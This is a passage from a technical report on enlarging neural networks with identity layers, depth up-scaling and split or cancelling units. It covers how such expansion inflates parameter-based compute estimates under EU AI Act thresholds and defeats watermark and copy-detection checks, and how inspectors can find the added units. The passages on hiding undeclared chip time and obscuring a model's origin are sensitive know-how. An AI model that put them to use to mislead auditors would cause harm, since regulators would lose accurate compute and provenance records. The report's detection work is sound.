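In a separate experiment with legal texts, *LLaMA Pro* compared different positions for eight identity layers. After training, the average score on general and legal tasks was 65.9 with the new layers spread through the model, 58.6 with all of them at the end and 15.1 with all of them at the beginning. The paper suggests that changes to the first layers disrupt the later layers that depend on them. Because all three versions computed the same function before training, someone who only wants a model to look deeper can insert identity layers anywhere, and an inspector shouldn't expect regular spacing.

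### Depth up-scaling

In depth up-scaling, other developers first repeat trained layers without zeroing anything. A repeated layer adds its contribution to the stream again, which changes the function, so the developers train the deeper model further to repair it. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) distinguishes stacking, which puts the new layers on top of the old ones, from interpolation, which puts the new layers between the old ones.

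Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, introduced the name and the best-known recipe. They built SOLAR from Mistral-7B as follows:

1. Make two copies of the 32-layer model.
2. Remove the last eight layers of the first copy, leaving layers 1 to 24.
3. Remove the first eight layers of the second copy, leaving layers 9 to 32.
4. Place the second copy on top of the first, which gives 48 layers.
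5. Train the whole model on more text.

In general, removing m layers from each copy of an n-layer model gives 2(n − m) layers. SOLAR keeps every original layer and includes layers 9 to 24 twice. The layers run out of order at only one point, where the second copy of layer 9 receives the output of layer 24 instead of layer 8. Doubling the model to 64 layers would feed the output of layer 32 into layer 1, a larger jump.

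Kim and colleagues report that performance fell below Mistral-7B's at first and recovered quickly with training. They attribute the fast recovery to the smaller jump. The trained model averaged 66.0 on six standard tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral-7B.

*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) gives scores for each stage of a similar expansion. KT, a Korean telecommunications company, trained a model of 8 billion parameters from scratch, then repeated layers from its middle to reach 48 layers and 11.5 billion parameters:

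| Test | Original | After repeating layers | After 100 billion more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.9 | 52.1 | 62.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 75.0 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| KMMLU (Korean knowledge) | 29.4 | 29.6 | 47.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 12.9 | 49.2 |

Most scores hardly changed when KT repeated the layers, and only the mathematics score fell noticeably. Similar scores don't show that the function stayed the same, because two models can have equal averages while answering individual questions differently. An inspector must compare outputs directly to tell an exact expansion from a nearly exact one.

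KT had chosen the layers to repeat so as to keep the disturbance small. Its developers measured the cosine similarity between the stream before and after each layer, and they repeated layers from between the 7th and the 29th, where the similarity was close to 1. Such a layer adds little compared with what is already in the stream. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1), the similarity is 0.995. If the layer's copy adds about the same again, the result is (10, 2) instead of (10, 1), which points in nearly the same direction.

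*Yi* (2024) had already used this measurement to explain why repeating 16 middle layers of the 32-layer Yi-6B had little effect on its output. *KAT-V1* (2025) found that about a quarter of the layers in Qwen2.5-32B left their input nearly unchanged. It repeated those layers to make an 80-layer model with 40 billion parameters, then trained that model further.

Several other developers say openly that they built their models by depth up-scaling. The Polish model Bielik follows SOLAR's recipe. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers deepened Mistral 7B v0.2 from 32 to 50 layers and trained it for two passes over 198 billion tokens. *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same construction with 1.1 trillion training tokens. Both reports say the developers removed eight layers from each copy, which would leave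 only 48, but they also give the number removed as m = 7, which leaves 50.

ServiceNow's *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* (2025) began as Pixtral-12B, a model for text and images. The developers increased the language part from 40 to 48 layers, then trained it on a large body of text. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025), which covers an earlier model in the series, compares several ways of making the new layers, including averaging existing ones. Duplicating middle layers gave the lowest loss at the start of training, but the enlarged model still performed worse until its developers trained it, using 100 billion tokens.

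SOLAR's recipe does not work equally well for every model. Rutherford, Karnjanaekarin and colleagues (2025) report in *JAI-1*, written with a team from Upstage, that they tried to enlarge Microsoft's Phi-3-medium from 40 to 64 layers this way. Training was unstable from the start. They then divided the model into ten groups of four layers and repeated only the four middle groups in place, two once and two twice. They also added connections so that a repeated group again received the output of the group that preceded it in the original model. These changes made training more stable. They also enlarged the model in other ways and trained it on 1.5 trillion tokens.

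Developers can also deepen a model in stages during its first training run. In *UpLoop* (2026), the model starts with a quarter of its final layers. The first growth step stacks two copies of those layers, and the second keeps the layers at both ends and repeats the middle ones so that they appear three times. Each copy also gets the original layer's state from Adam, the training algorithm, which keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight.

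### Why two half-blocks do not make a whole

Another way to add depth, by analogy with neuron splitting, is to replace one residual block with two copies and halve the output of each. This preserves the function if the copies run in parallel. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Path-Level Network Transformation for Efficient Architecture Search*, replace a layer with N parallel copies, divide each output by N and add the results. All the copies receive the same input, so the sum equals the original output.

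Two copies in a row receive different inputs, because the first changes the stream before the second reads it:

one block: x + F(x)
two half-blocks: u = x + ½F(x), then u + ½F(u)

The results agree only if F(u) = F(x). Suppose the stream is a single number, 100, and the block adds a tenth of whatever it receives. The original block gives 110. The first half-block gives 105, and the second receives 105 and adds half of 10.5, giving 110.25. If F is smooth and its contribution is small, the error is about ¼·F′(x)·F(x), where F′ is the slope of F. In this example, that is ¼ × 0.1 × 10 = 0.25.

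Repeating the block at full strength, as in depth up-scaling, gives 121, so half-blocks come closer to the original in this example but still aren't exact. Normalising the stream before each block doesn't generally remove the error, because the first half-block usually changes the stream's direction as well as its length.

A transformer layer can be split exactly into two layers at one point, between its attention and feed-forward blocks. The first new layer keeps the original attention block, and its feed-forward down-projection is set to zero. The second keeps the original feed-forward block, with a zero attention output matrix. The residual stream receives the same two updates as before because the zeroed block in each layer adds nothing.

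### Exactness, training and traces

Identity layers and depth up-scaling can produce models of the same shape, but they differ in what the developer has to do afterwards and in what an inspector can find:

| | Identity layers | Depth up-scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Function after the change | The same for every input | Different, though scores may hardly move |
| Further training | Optional | Needed to repair the function |
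| Added layers before training | Add nothing to the stream | Exact copies of trained layers |
| Original layers before training | All present, in the original order | All present in SOLAR's recipe, with some repeated |

Identity layers are therefore the obvious choice for disguising a model cheaply, because with depth up-scaling the developer has to either train the model further or accept that it is somewhat altered.

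Before any training, repeated layers are easy to recognise. In SOLAR's initial 48-layer model, layers 9 to 24 have the same weights as layers 25 to 40, in the same order. An inspector can find these matches without access to Mistral-7B. Each identity layer made by LLaMA Pro's method also matches a neighbouring layer, except in its two zeroed projections. If the developer fills the layer's other weights with random numbers instead of copying them, the layers no longer match, but the zeroed projections remain.

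Training changes these weights only in layers the developer hasn't frozen. Ociepa and colleagues froze none of the original layers when they trained Bielik further. LLaMA Pro's developers froze all 32 layers from Llama 2, so anyone with both sets of weights can match those layers exactly, even after 80 billion tokens of training. To make LLaMA Pro – Instruct, the instruction-following version, they fine-tuned all 40 layers, so an inspector can't rely on exact equality for that version.

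## How expansion misleads estimates of size, compute and origin

An inspector who has no reason to suspect an expansion will count the parameters, use the count to estimate training compute with C ≈ 6ND, and compare the weights with those of other models. She won't search for repeated layers or zeroed projections. If the network has been expanded, her count is correct for the file but larger than that of the network the developer trained, so her compute estimate is too high. The weight comparison either can't be run or may miss a real relationship between the models.

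### Parameter counts

How much the parameter count grows depends on which widths the developer enlarges. A weight matrix connects two sets of units, so its parameter count is the product of their widths. Enlarging both widths by a factor of k multiplies that count by k², while enlarging only one multiplies it by k.

Three widths matter in a transformer: the length of the residual stream, the combined length of the attention heads and the number of hidden units in the feed-forward blocks. Every large matrix has the stream on one side. On the other side it has the heads, the hidden units or, in the token tables, the vocabulary. The table shows what this means for Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The figures are billions of parameters:

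| Change | Attention | Feed-forward | Token tables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 4.33 | 0.26 | 6.7 |
| Twice as many attention heads | 4.29 | 4.33 | 0.26 | 8.9 |
| Twice as many hidden units | 2.15 | 8.66 | 0.26 | 11.1 |
| 32 identity layers added | 4.29 | 8.66 | 0.26 | 13.2 |
| Stream twice as long | 4.29 | 8.66 | 0.52 | 13.5 |
| All three widths doubled | 8.59 | 17.31 | 0.52 | 26.4 |

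Doubling any one width at most doubles the model's size, while doubling all three nearly quadruples it. The increase is slightly less than fourfold because the vocabulary stays the same, so the token tables only double.

### Training compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, expands it to 14 billion parameters and trains it on 20 billion more tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the first stage, which is the same size as Llama 2 7B's training run, takes 8.4 × 10²² operations. The second takes about 1.7 × 10²¹, which brings the total to about 8.6 × 10²².

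The inspector has a file with 14 billion parameters and a statement that training used 2.02 trillion tokens. She estimates the training compute as 6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (2.02 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²³ floating-point operations, which is nearly twice the true figure.

In general, let N₀ and D₀ be the parameters and training tokens before the expansion, and let N₁ be the parameters and D₁ the additional tokens after it. Then

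true compute = 6N₀D₀ + 6N₁D₁
estimate from the final size = 6N₁(D₀ + D₁)
excess = 6(N₁ − N₀)D₀.

The estimate is too high because it counts the new parameters for tokens that the model processed before those parameters were added. Training after the expansion doesn't change the size of this excess, but makes it a smaller share of the total. The estimate is at most N₁/N₀ times the real amount, and it reaches that limit when the developer does no further training. If someone doubled all three widths of Llama 2 7B without training it further, the formula would give 3.2 × 10²³ operations, almost four times the real amount.

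A developer who grows a model openly to save money causes the same error. A model might have a quarter of its eventual number of layers for the first third of its training tokens, half for the second third and all of them for the last. Its training would then take only 58 per cent of the compute that the formula gives for the final size, leaving out the token tables. The inspector therefore needs to know how many tokens the model processed at each size, not just the total.

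Because N₁ is larger than N₀, expansion always makes the compute estimate too high, so it can't by itself hide a training run that exceeds a legal compute threshold. A developer who wanted a low estimate would have to understate the number of tokens or remove parameters after training.

### European thresholds and reused weights

The European Union has two such thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indication, and a model with narrow abilities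 can exceed the threshold without being general-purpose.

The expanded model in the example has a true training compute of 8.6 × 10²², which is below 10²³, but the estimate based on its final size is above 10²³.

The guidelines use compute instead of parameter count partly because compute combines the size of the model with the amount of training data. Expansion can still distort the estimate, because the suggested formula for compute, C ≈ 6PD, multiplies the amount of training data, D, by the total number of parameters, P. A provider whose model changed size has to apply the formula to each stage separately and add the results.

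Under the guidelines for the 10²⁵ threshold, the compute used to train existing weights counts towards the total for any new model a provider builds from them, for instance by using them as the starting point for training. Expansion also starts from existing weights, so the 8.4 × 10²² operations in the example would count in full, but they would be calculated from the model's size when they took place.

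The 10²³ threshold uses a narrower definition, which counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. But the guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as work on the same model. If one company trains the original and expands it, both stages should count under this definition too.

The European Commission does not require providers to count the compute that trained an existing model if they only distil it, which means training a new model to imitate its outputs. They do have to count that compute if they copy the model's weights.

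The Commission allows providers' estimates to be off by up to 30 per cent of the reported figure, which is enough to cover the error from a modest expansion such as LLaMA Pro's. Training Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Training the expanded model, with 8.3 billion parameters, on a further 80 billion tokens added at most 4.0 × 10²¹. The real number is lower because frozen layers need less computation. The total is therefore about 8.8 × 10²², but using the final size for all the tokens gives 1.04 × 10²³. That estimate is wrong by only 15 per cent, so it would be accurate enough for the Commission even though it lies on the other side of the threshold from the correct total. In the example with 14 billion parameters, the error is about half the reported figure, which is outside the margin.

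LLaMA Pro's developers modified a model, Llama 2, that they had not trained. Under a separate rule in the guidelines, people who modify someone else's model become the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. LLaMA Pro's further training used about 5 per cent. An exact expansion with no training uses almost no compute, so it would not make anyone a provider under this rule, however large the resulting file. This fits the rule's purpose of covering changes that significantly affect what a model can do.

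This rule is also the one place where an inflated model could make someone's obligations look smaller. The threshold is a fraction of the original's compute, so overestimating the original raises it:

| | Compute attributed to the original | One third |
|---|---|---|
| True size, 7 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Expanded size, 14 billion parameters | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10²² |

A company that spent 4 × 10²² operations modifying the model would exceed the true threshold, but if it calculated the original's compute from the expanded file, it would conclude that it was safely below. When the company can neither find out nor estimate the original's compute, the guidelines instead set a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

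The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not postpone the obligations for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

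A company that sells models in Europe therefore has a reason not to exaggerate how much compute it used in training. If it advertises an expanded model as trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it risks legal duties that the real training run would not have triggered. It could avoid them by telling the Commission the true figure, but the Commission would then have a record that contradicts the company's advertising.

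### Accounting for chip time

The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation.

In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes that Nvidia's A100 chip has a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and that training achieves 50 per cent of that speed, a share called utilisation. At that rate, the expanded model's true compute corresponds to about 159,000 chip-hours, compared with 314,000 for the estimate from its final size.

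Expansion raises the chip time estimated from a model's size but does not alter records of chip use, so the two figures should disagree after an honest expansion. An inspector with both figures could notice the gap. A dishonest developer could use the same gap to hide undeclared chip time. Suppose the records show 314,000 hours, of which 159,000 went into the declared model and 155,000 into something undeclared. The original 7-billion-parameter model would account for only about half of the total, but the expanded model appears to account for all of it, because the chip time calculated from its size matches the records.

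The developer could mislead an inspector in a similar way without expanding the network, by claiming that the chips ran at 25 per cent utilisation. The inspector might challenge such a low figure, whereas the expanded file appears to support an ordinary one. The inspector could ask for copies of the model saved earlier in training, but the developer could easily expand those too, so the inspector would have to examine them for added units as carefully as the final model.

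### Comparing weights of different shapes

A test of whether two models share an origin can fail simply because their matrices have different shapes. The clearest evidence comes from watermarks, which are messages that an owner puts into a model during training. To read a white-box watermark, the owner needs access to the model's weights or internal values. A typical scheme reduces the weights of one layer to a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a secret key and reads each result as a 1 if it is positive and a 0 otherwise.

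For example, suppose a layer's four units have the values (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1), and the key has the rows (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying the key by these values gives 0.5 and −0.6, so the message is 10. If someone adds a unit with the value 0.4 at the front, the list has five values but each row of the key still has four, so they can't be multiplied.

If the owner discards the smallest entry to restore the length, this removes 0.1, which belonged to an original unit. The remaining list, (0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.5), gives results of 0.1 and 1.0, and the message becomes 11. The added unit's entry is still in the list, which puts the other three in the wrong positions.

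Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, tested nine published watermarks against zero units, cancelling groups and neuron splitting. They also disguised the added units by reordering and rescaling. The marked models included image classifiers, an image generator and a captioning model. All performed exactly as well after the expansion as before, and one classifier's accuracy stayed at 91.55 per cent. But none of the published procedures could read its watermark. Eight could not run on the expanded models' new shapes. The ninth, Greedy Residuals, ran but got up to 57.57 per cent of the bits wrong, when random guessing would get about half wrong.

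Yan and colleagues then trimmed each layer back to its original size by removing the units with the smallest average weights. Most of the watermarks were still unreadable, often when the added units had made up less than 5 per cent of the layer. The exception was a scheme called Lottery, which survived once the sizes matched. It stores its message as a QR code in the pattern of weights that remain after pruning. These results date from 2023, and Jiang and colleagues have since reported recovering every watermark they tested.

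### When trimming is enough

Trimming worked better for a method that compares what the hidden units compute. DeepJudge, a platform for detecting copied models, gives two models the same inputs and measures how far apart their internal values are. A small distance suggests copying, and an unmodified copy has a distance of zero. Four of its six measures need access to the models' internal values. None of the four could run on an expanded model, but Yan and colleagues also report the distances after trimming:

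| Measure | Copy if below | Zero units | Cancelling groups | Split neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron outputs | 1.79 | 3.82 | 259.20 | 0.03 |
| Neuron activations | 6.14 | 113.78 | 8.1 | 1.31 |
| Layer outputs | 6.89 | 8.16 | 1,309.98 | 1.61 |
| Layer activations | 3.01 | 3.17 | 7.97 | 0.88 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that DeepJudge fails to identify the stolen model. Their figures support this for zero units and cancelling groups, which exceed all four thresholds, but not for split neurons, which stay below them. DeepJudge would therefore still recognise the copy with split neurons after trimming.

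A likely reason is that splitting adds nothing new to the layer, so a trimmed layer still contains mostly familiar values. A cancelling group adds new values, and a method that works inside the layer measures them before they cancel.

Splitting nevertheless defeated most of the watermarks, including DeepSigns, which also reads the values of hidden units. After trimming, 47.59 per cent of its bits were wrong, above the 42.68 per cent threshold for counting the message as lost. According to Jiang and colleagues, such failures occur because most watermark readers look for particular units in particular positions. An inspector therefore can't predict from the type of expansion alone whether a comparison will fail. The DeepJudge figures are preliminary, and none of these experiments used a language model.

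Trimming an expanded language model can mislead an inspector. Suppose a developer splits every hidden unit of a feed-forward block into two identical copies, each with half the original outgoing weights. If the inspector removes one copy of each unit, the matrices return to their original shapes, but the block contributes only half as much to the residual stream as it did originally. Statistics that scale with those outgoing weights, such as their standard deviation, are also half their original values.

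Added layers cause a similar problem by shifting the positions of the original ones. LLaMA Pro has 40 layers, made by adding a new one after every four of Llama 2's 32. If an inspector cuts the last eight and compares the rest with Llama 2's layers in order, only the first four comparisons pair a layer with itself. The fifth layer is an added one, so Llama 2's fifth is now the sixth, and after another added layer, its ninth is now the eleventh. The cut also removes Llama 2's last six layers, although the uncut file contains all 32.

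All these errors make related models look unrelated, so a comparison that can't run, or that finds no similarity after crude trimming, is not evidence that the developer trained the model independently. The inspector has to find and remove the added parts first, or use a method such as *FNF* that does not need matching sizes.

### What expansion costs the developer

Creating the added units takes almost no computation, but running the enlarged model takes more than running the original. Doubling a model from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, at two bytes each, increases its size from 14 gigabytes to 28 and roughly doubles the operations needed to generate each token. For a single user, speed usually depends on how quickly the chip can read the weights from memory, so the larger model generates text at about half the speed. Further training also takes about twice as much computation per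 token.

Some expansions also need extra memory during use. A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In Llama 2 7B, this takes about half a megabyte per token, or 2.1 gigabytes for a text of 4,096 tokens. Ordinary software stores keys and values even for identity layers, which contribute nothing, so adding 32 of them doubles this memory. Doubling the number of attention heads, along with their keys and values, has the same effect. Extra hidden units in the feed-forward blocks don't increase this memory.

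A developer can avoid most of these costs by running the original model privately and giving the expanded one to inspectors or the public. Whoever downloads the larger file then bears the extra expense. The developer bears it only if an inspector can require that customers use the same model she examines.

An exactly expanded model with 14 billion parameters gets the same test scores as the original with 7 billion, so it looks weak for its size. The developer can't easily avoid this effect on the model's reputation, which makes expansion less useful to a company that wants to appear capable of large training runs. Poor scores don't prove expansion, however, because a model that had 14 billion parameters throughout training could also score badly if its training data were poor.

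## Finding added units and layers in the weights

Exact expansions leave patterns in the weights that ordinary training would almost never produce, such as rows of zeros, rows that point in the same direction, and outgoing weights that cancel. If nobody has trained the model since the expansion, an inspector can find many of these patterns by examining the weight file, without the original model or any test inputs.

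### Units and layers that contribute nothing

The norm of a list of weights is its length as a vector, so it is zero only if every weight is zero. The inspector calculates the norms of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights separately. If the outgoing norm is zero, she can delete the unit. If the incoming norm is zero, the unit gives the same output for every input, and she can delete it after adding its contribution to the next layer's constants. For example, a ReLU unit whose incoming weights are all zero, with a constant of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, always adds 6 to the input of the unit it feeds.

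The inspector can apply the same test to larger parts of a transformer by looking for attention heads with a zero output slice and blocks with a zero output projection. In LLaMA Pro's initial 40-layer model, this test would find all eight added layers. The test initially misses a block built from cancelling pairs, because none of its matrices is zero, so the inspector has to merge the pairs and repeat the test.

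In a ReLU network without a residual stream, an added layer has to pass its input on, so its weights can't all be zero, but they don't have to form an identity matrix. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, point out that a unit acts linearly if it reads from another ReLU layer and its incoming weights and constant are all non-negative. Its inputs are never negative, so neither is its sum, and ReLU leaves the sum unchanged. If every unit in a layer is like this, the layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds constants, and the inspector can fold it into the next layer.

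For example, the network from the first section has hidden values 7 and 1 for the input (1, 1), and its outgoing weights, 2 and −6, give an output of 8. Suppose an extra layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) turns these values into 8 and 9, and the outgoing weights are now 10 and −8. The output is still 80 − 72 = 8. Multiplying (10, −8) by the extra layer's matrix gives the original weights (2, −6), so the layer can be removed.

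### Grouping and merging twin units

Split units and cancelling groups have ordinary norms, so the inspector has to compare units with each other. Copies of a ReLU unit may differ by a positive scale factor, even when nobody meant to disguise them. In *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*, Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025) split a unit by multiplying each copy's incoming and outgoing weights by that copy's own factor, with the squares of the factors adding up to 1. With factors of 0.6 and 0.8, the copies contribute 36 and 64 per cent of the original output. This keeps the length of the weight vector the same, which Zhang and colleagues need for their study of training, but it makes the copies' incoming weights proportional rather than equal.

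The merging algorithm of Yan and colleagues therefore removes the scale first. For each layer, the inspector does the following:

1. Divide each unit's incoming weights and constant by their joint norm, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number.
2. Group the units whose incoming weights and constants now match.
3. Replace each group with one unit that has these incoming weights and the sum of the group's outgoing weights.
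4. Delete any unit whose outgoing weights are now zero.

The table applies this to an expanded version of 3·ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(−x). It has the same kinds of added units as the six-unit layer in the section on width, but two of them now have a different scale:

| Hidden unit | Outgoing weight | Norm | Normalised weight and constant | Outgoing weight × norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x + 1) | 5 | 2.24 | 0.894, 0.447 | 11.18 |
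| ReLU(4x + 2) | −1 | 4.47 | 0.894, 0.447 | −4.47 |
| ReLU(−x) | −1 | 1 | −1, 0 | −1 |
| ReLU(4x + 9) | 0 | 9.85 | 0.406, 0.914 | 0 |
| ReLU(x + 3) | 7 | 3.16 | 0.316, 0.949 | 22.14 |
| ReLU(10x + 30) | −0.7 | 31.62 | 0.316, 0.949 | −22.14 |

The first two units merge into one with outgoing weight 6.71. The last two merge into a unit with outgoing weight 0, which the inspector deletes along with the zero unit. She is left with

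6.71·ReLU(0.894x + 0.447) − ReLU(−x),

which is the original function with the original number of units. At x = 1 it gives 9, as it should. The weights are not the original ones, though: the first unit had incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3, and nothing in the expanded file shows this.

Other activation functions need slightly different rules. GELU units match only if their incoming weights are equal without rescaling. Tanh units also match if their weights and constants are negatives of each other, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). In that case, the inspector subtracts one outgoing weight from the other.

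In a gated feed-forward block, the gate rows of two copies must be equal, but their up-projection rows can differ by any factor except zero, because the unit's output is linear in the up-projection. For the same reason, a developer can split a gated unit by dividing its up-projection row instead of its outgoing weights. Suppose the gate gives 2 after activation, the up-projection gives 5 and the outgoing weight is 1, so the unit contributes 10. Two units with the same gate row and outgoing weight, and up-projections that give 1 and 4, also contribute 2 + 8 = 10.

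To check for both kinds of splitting, an inspector can group units by gate row alone. For each unit in a group, she multiplies every outgoing weight by every up-projection weight to get a matrix, then adds up the group's matrices. The rank of the sum is the smallest number of units with that gate row that could produce the same output as the group.

### Why the search starts at the first layer

Copied units in one layer can make copies in the next layer harder to detect. Suppose a first-layer unit has two identical copies, and a second-layer unit originally read it with weight 6. If the second-layer unit also has two copies, one could read the first-layer copies with weights (5, 1) and the other with weights (2, 4). Both receive six times the first-layer unit's output, so their own outputs are always equal. But their incoming weights point in different directions, so normalising the weights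 doesn't make them match. If the inspector merges the first-layer copies first, each second-layer copy has a single incoming weight of 6, and the match is obvious.

Units that always output 0 cause the same difficulty. The second-layer weights applied to such a first-layer unit can take any value without changing the network's function, so filling them with random numbers would make two copies of a network look unrelated.

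The first hidden layer doesn't have this problem because it reads the data directly, and the developer can't add copies to the data without changing the model's inputs. Yan and colleagues therefore start at that layer and work towards the output. In a transformer, the search starts with the token table.

An inspector may need to search for removable units more than once, because deleting one unit can make another removable. Suppose an added first-layer unit feeds only one second-layer unit, whose own outgoing weights are zero. On the first pass, the first-layer unit appears to be in use. Once the inspector deletes the second-layer unit, she can remove the first-layer unit too. She should repeat the search until a pass finds nothing to remove.

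### Rounding and tolerance

Yan and colleagues look up normalised weights in a hash table, which finds only exact matches. Rounding can break these matches. Many models store weights in the 16-bit format bfloat16, where rounding can change a number by about 0.4 per cent. An unscaled copy is identical to the original, but a copy multiplied by 3 usually isn't an exact multiple of it, so the inspector has to accept small differences.

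Choosing a tolerance is easy if the enlarged network hasn't been trained further. If rounding changes each weight by at most 0.4 per cent, the cosine similarity between a copy and its original is at least 0.99999. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.016. A layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units, which form about 61 million pairs. If their directions were random, even the most similar pair would almost certainly have a similarity below 0.1. Trained units aren't random, and some will be more alike than this, but the wide gap between 0.1 and 0.99999 leaves plenty of room for a tolerance.

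The comparison also takes little compute. With 22,016 hidden units in each of 32 layers, comparing the gate rows of all pairs takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about a second at the speed the European Commission assumes for an A100 chip.

With looser tolerances, the grouping can depend on which unit the inspector starts with. Suppose three units have the same constant and incoming weights of 5, 6 and 7, and she accepts differences of up to 1. If she starts a group with the first unit, the second can join but the third can't, which leaves two groups. If she starts with the second, all three units form one group.

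*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) analyses this problem for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Without a tolerance, the inspector can sort the units by their incoming weights and merge neighbours, which takes time that grows only slightly faster than the number of units. With a tolerance, the paper's grouping method takes time proportional to the square of that number in the worst case, and may leave more units than necessary. The paper also proves that deciding whether changes within the tolerance could reduce the network to a given size is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This matters little for an untrained expansion, because its copies form tight groups that are far apart.

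The tolerance also applies to the sums. In the table above, rounding might make the last two outgoing weights add up to 0.05 instead of 0. That is large compared with some ordinary weights but tiny compared with 22.14, so the inspector should compare the remainder with the terms in the sum.

### What rank can and cannot show

Rank is most useful for detecting a wider residual stream. When HyperCloning doubles the stream, each matrix W inside the blocks becomes

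½ · [ W W ; W W ].

The singular values of this matrix are those of W plus an equal number of zeros. For example, if W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), its singular values are 3 and 1. The enlarged matrix has rows (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), each appearing twice. It maps (x, x) to (Wx, Wx), stretching it by the same factor as W stretches x, and maps (x, −x) to zero because the two halves cancel. Its singular values are therefore 3, 1, 0 and 0. In a model with a stream width of 8,192, an inspector who found 4,096 zero singular values in matrix after matrix would have strong reason to suspect that the original width was 4,096.

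The noise that Samragh and colleagues add can remove these zeros. In the earlier example with W = 6, the plain enlargement has rank 1, but the noisy version with rows (5, 1) and (2, 4) has rank 2 and singular values of about 6.1 and 2.9.

The token table is a better place to look. It only writes to the stream, so there is no second input block where the noise could be subtracted. A doubled table still contains each vector twice, so its rank can't exceed the original width. Padding with zeros or with the average also leaves the rank unchanged, because the new columns are zero or combinations of the old ones. Rotating the stream doesn't change the rank either, although after a rotation no two coordinates look like copies.

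The token table shows only which directions the stream uses at the start. To prove that the extra width is unused throughout the model, the inspector assumes that the vectors entering the first block lie in the table's 4,096 directions and checks that whatever the block adds also lies in them. If it does, the vectors entering the second block lie in them too, and she can repeat the check for each remaining block.

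Rank often doesn't reveal added hidden units, because a matrix has only as many singular values as its smaller dimension. In Llama 2 7B, the gate matrix of a feed-forward block has 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, so it has 4,096 singular values. Copying every hidden unit doubles the rows to 22,016 but doesn't add singular values. If the matrix had full rank before, it still does, and exact copies make each singular value 1.41 times as large. The outgoing matrix also keeps its full rank of 4,096.

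The rank of the weight matrix can reveal a copied unit if the hidden layer was narrower than its input before the copying. For example, copying one of two units that read three inputs gives a three-by-three matrix of rank 2, which shows that one row is redundant. But feed-forward layers in transformers are nearly always wider than the residual stream, so the inspector needs the pairwise comparison.

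Farrugia-Roberts points out that without activation functions, a network would never need more hidden units than it has inputs or outputs, and matrix rank would give the number it needs. Activation functions let each unit bend the function in a different place, so a thousand units can take the same two inputs and all be necessary.

### What the exact tests guarantee

A network is reducible if a smaller network of the same kind could compute exactly the same function. In 1992, the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that tanh networks with one hidden layer can be reducible in only four ways. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists them and gives a way to remove each:

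| What the inspector finds | What she does |
|---|---|
| A unit with zero outgoing weights | Deletes it |
| A unit with zero incoming weights | Deletes it and adds its fixed contribution to the output's constant |
| Two units with equal incoming weights and constants | Merges them and adds their outgoing weights |
| Two units with opposite incoming weights and constants | Merges them and subtracts one unit's outgoing weights from the other's |

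If none of these applies, no tanh network with a single, smaller hidden layer computes the same function. This is because tanh units whose incoming weights and constants differ by more than a sign are linearly independent, meaning that a combination of them sums to zero on every input only if it multiplies each unit by zero.

By the theorem, the smallest network is also unique, apart from the order and signs of its units. If two people expand the same irreducible network in different ways, the inspector can reduce both results to the same weights. With tanh, she therefore recovers the original weights as well as the original size, because tanh units lack the free scale factor that ReLU units have. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for any number of inputs and outputs, and shows that its results for tanh carry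 over to the logistic sigmoid.

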